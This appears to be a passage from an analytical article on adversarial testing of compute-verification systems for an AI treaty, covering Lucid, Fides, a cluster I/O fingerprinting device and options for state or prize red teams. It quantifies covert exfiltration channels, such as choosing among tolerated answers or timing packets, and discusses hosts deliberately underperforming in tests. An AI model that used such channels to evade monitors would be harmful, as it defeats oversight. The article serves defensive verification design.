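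Amodo's own assessment of the field suggests that few people are doing adversarial testing. Amodo graded the engineering work needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. According to Lucid Computing, the assessment ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. Work on attacking recomputation systems had not started. Work on securing the recomputation servers, on physical security and on confirming that taps are correctly installed was not on track. *Fides*, an open-source software project that follows the same list, reports that the active parts included recomputation algorithms and methods for handling answers that cannot be reproduced exactly.

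Amodo has a commercial interest in these grades, since low ones strengthen the case for funding. Lucid's agreement adds little independent confirmation, because it cites the grades to support its own project and the two firms present their work together. But the pattern is believable, because a programmer can improve an algorithm at a desk, while an attack on an installed system needs expensive hardware, an owner who will allow it and people skilled at breaking such systems.

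*Fides* also shows how a project's tests of its own methods can be too easy. It simulates a device that declares only ordinary use but secretly runs a training step, and one of its methods caught the device in all 20 trials. By the exact form of the 3/m rule, this puts the miss rate below about 14% for that attack. However, the project supplied both the attack and the defense, and the chip activity was simulated. *Fides* describes its classifier, which distinguishes training from ordinary use, as not robust against an adversary.

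### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

A third project has a detailed design but no hardware yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The lead author also wrote the working paper rejecting mutually trusted chips, and the device doesn't rely on them either. It is meant to stop an operator who trains a secret model from getting it out of the building unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the training.

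The device hashes the contents of all traffic, and the verifier can later demand the data behind any hash. An operator could still hide a message in the parts of the traffic that nobody recomputes, such as the numbers in each data packet's header that the sender can choose freely. The device overwrites these with random numbers.

Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them too, so the two sides choose them together. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and combine them:

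r = r_P ⊕ r_V

Here r_P is the prover's number, r_V is the verifier's, and ⊕ gives 1 for each bit where they differ. If either side picks at random, the result is random, whatever the other side does. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them. Optical splitters let each side check the device's work without trusting the other's processors.

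The largest remaining leak comes from the tolerance that recomputation needs. If the verifier accepts small differences in a model's answers, the operator can choose among the acceptable answers to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this hides about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits per second

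A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so in the worst case, with every GPU fully occupied and the operator controlling every answer, the operator could smuggle it out in about 2.3 days. The operator could also send data by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day, so the same model would take millions of years. Software that makes answers exactly reproducible would close most of the leak through answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software, apparently with little loss of speed.

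Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. The estimate does not cover equipping a large data center. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center is about 2,500 times faster. Other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, but those devices had a single owner who trusted them.

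Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the design. A useful first target could be as small as one AI server, one device and one server to check the results, so several teams could each have a copy. Those tests would not cover the building. The design assumes that data has no other path out of the data center, but an operator who owns the building could try to send data out through radio signals, power lines or even heat.

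### What a hired team cannot reproduce

In the earlier working paper, Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which a government colludes with all of its domestic companies. A hired red team falls short of that adversary in several ways, but organizers can compensate for some of these shortcomings.

A red team's lack of time is the hardest disadvantage to make up for. Lucid's project lasts 18 months and its servers must keep working for the institute, so the attackers probably can't ruin one chip after another, as a state could. A state would also have no deadline for publishing its findings.

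A red team cannot force Nvidia to certify a false key, but the organizers can simulate such pressure by giving the team a working key and checking whether the other layers catch the forged report. They could also give the team a guard's badge to simulate a bribe. Such a test would directly examine Lucid's claim that its system does not depend on a single root of trust. It would not show how likely a state is to obtain the key or bribe a guard.

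An intelligence service can also find out what the inspectors plan to look for, or place someone on the team that installs the equipment. Milton argues that early development can happen in public but that red-teaming needs attackers and defenders with nation-state-level experience. Few such people work for private security firms, and those who do may not be free to use what they learned in government.

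The institute also differs from a treaty host because it agreed to take part and has no reason to lie about where its cables run. A state that wanted to cheat could prepare its building before the inspectors arrived. Cankaya expects that an attacker who could not defeat a correctly installed system might instead tamper with the supply chain, construction or installed hardware. Lucid says confirming correct installation is one of the hardest parts of scaling up.

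A deceptive host could also blame a failed check on a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants tests to establish which false alarms are normal and what causes them. Pilots with willing operators are well suited to this, since a year's record of genuine faults from Lucid's 16 GPUs would help a verifier judge whether a state's excuses were plausible.

Supporters have a strong reply to the list of missing powers. A red team can fail a hundred times and publish the one attack that worked, but a state that wants to keep its cheating secret can't afford a single visible failure. If each violation has probability d of detection, and the state needs n violations, its chance of escaping detection is

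(1 − d)^n

A system that a red team occasionally beats could still deter a state, because a state that keeps cheating would have to escape detection repeatedly. The model in *Fides* predicts that checking a small random sample will catch a hidden training step about 46% of the time in one reporting period. Over ten periods, the chance of escaping falls to 0.54^10, or about 0.2%. The state would also have to make the verifier's equipment produce believable records, because missing records would raise suspicion.

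The reply holds only if each attempt depends partly on luck. If a state has rehearsed on a replica and found a flaw that works every time, d is zero and more reporting periods do not help. Red teams should therefore report how reliably an attack works, as well as whether it worked once. A treaty with frequent checks may be able to tolerate an attack that succeeds half the time, but an attack that always succeeds would defeat the system until someone fixed the flaw.

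### How long a good result lasts

A system that passes a demanding test may not stay secure for long. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

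Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion times less. Two years without a successful attack had been reasonable evidence that HAWK was sound, but that evidence depended on how well people could search for flaws at the time, and a better searcher made it obsolete in less than three days.

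HAWK is an imperfect comparison for verification equipment because anyone can study its mathematical design on a computer, while an attack on a sealed server may need rare tools and access to the building. AI is more likely to speed up the search for flaws in firmware, network software and attestation code, which are large parts of Lucid's system. AI already finds flaws in similar programs. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes Anthropic's report that Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

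HAWK also gives some reason for optimism. The researchers found the weakness before anyone had deployed the scheme, and $100,000 is little compared with the cost of a data center. Builders could run the same kind of search on every new version of a verification system. The workshop summary reports a talk by Adam Chlipala of MIT on how cheaper formal verification could eliminate many software and hardware flaws by using mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of error.

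Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend largely on how quickly engineers can repair a flaw. They can replace bad software in days if both states agree to the update, but they can't repair a back door in a finished chip, so finding one could disable part of the system for years. Cankaya and colleagues avoid jointly trusted processors partly for this reason.

A single verdict at the end of Lucid's 18 months would become outdated. AI tools may improve so much during the project that a mechanism that passed early would fail the same team's attack at the end. A published result would be more useful if it included which AI tools the attackers used and how long they ran them. Testers could then repeat the software attacks with each new generation of models and save the slower physical attacks for major hardware changes.

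### State teams, prizes and a rival as host

Organizers could strengthen these tests in three main ways, each of which would supply something that Lucid's arrangement lacks.

| Next step | What it would add | What would still be missing | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state red team | Skills and tools close to a real adversary's | Independence from one government's interests | Milton has proposed one for Britain |
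| A public prize | Many attackers with different ideas | Long physical access, and pressure on vendors or staff | *Fides* mentions an open competition by the Compute Verification Project |
| A test hosted by a rival | A host with its own laboratories and a reason to win | Certainty that the rival used its best attacks | No such AI test yet |

Milton wants the UK's AI Security Institute to start as an outside reviewer of existing pilots and then set up its own verification team, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises Britain on cyber threats. He estimates that even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. There is a precedent for this kind of test. Milton writes that around 1988 to 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing confidential information.

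A state team would be the best available substitute for a hostile state, but its government might not let it publish. An agency that found a flaw in a common chip might prefer to keep it secret, because it could use the flaw against foreign computers. Its government might also expect to be inspected under the treaty one day, which would be another reason for secrecy. Lucid's rule that both sides settle the publication terms before testing would matter even more with a state team, but an agency might refuse it.

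Prizes suit problems that many people can work on with few resources. The Compute Verification Project's competition is about telling training apart from ordinary use, which contestants can work on with recorded or simulated data. A prize would attract people whom no agency would hire, and contestants can use AI to search for flaws. But a prize would be a poor way to test a guarded building, and a state that had found a reliable attack would be very unlikely to reveal it for prize money. IFP's proposed contest would be closer to treaty conditions because each team would control real chips.

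A test hosted by a rival would add the most evidence, because the verifier has reason to distrust the people who would be handling the equipment. Unlike the hosts of the 1988 experiment, they would also be trying to cheat. Milton wants verification to be a central topic at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

A rival that expected to cheat later would have a reason to lose on purpose. It could use its second-best attacks in the test and save its best for the treaty. A successful attack would therefore show that the equipment can be beaten, but a pass would be weaker evidence that it can't, because the host may have held back. Two changes would reduce this problem. The hosts could share their attack teams with a neutral country that had no reason to hold back. Each side could also attack copies of its own equipment at home before sending it abroad, since a state that relied on the equipment would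 want to find any flaw before its rival did.
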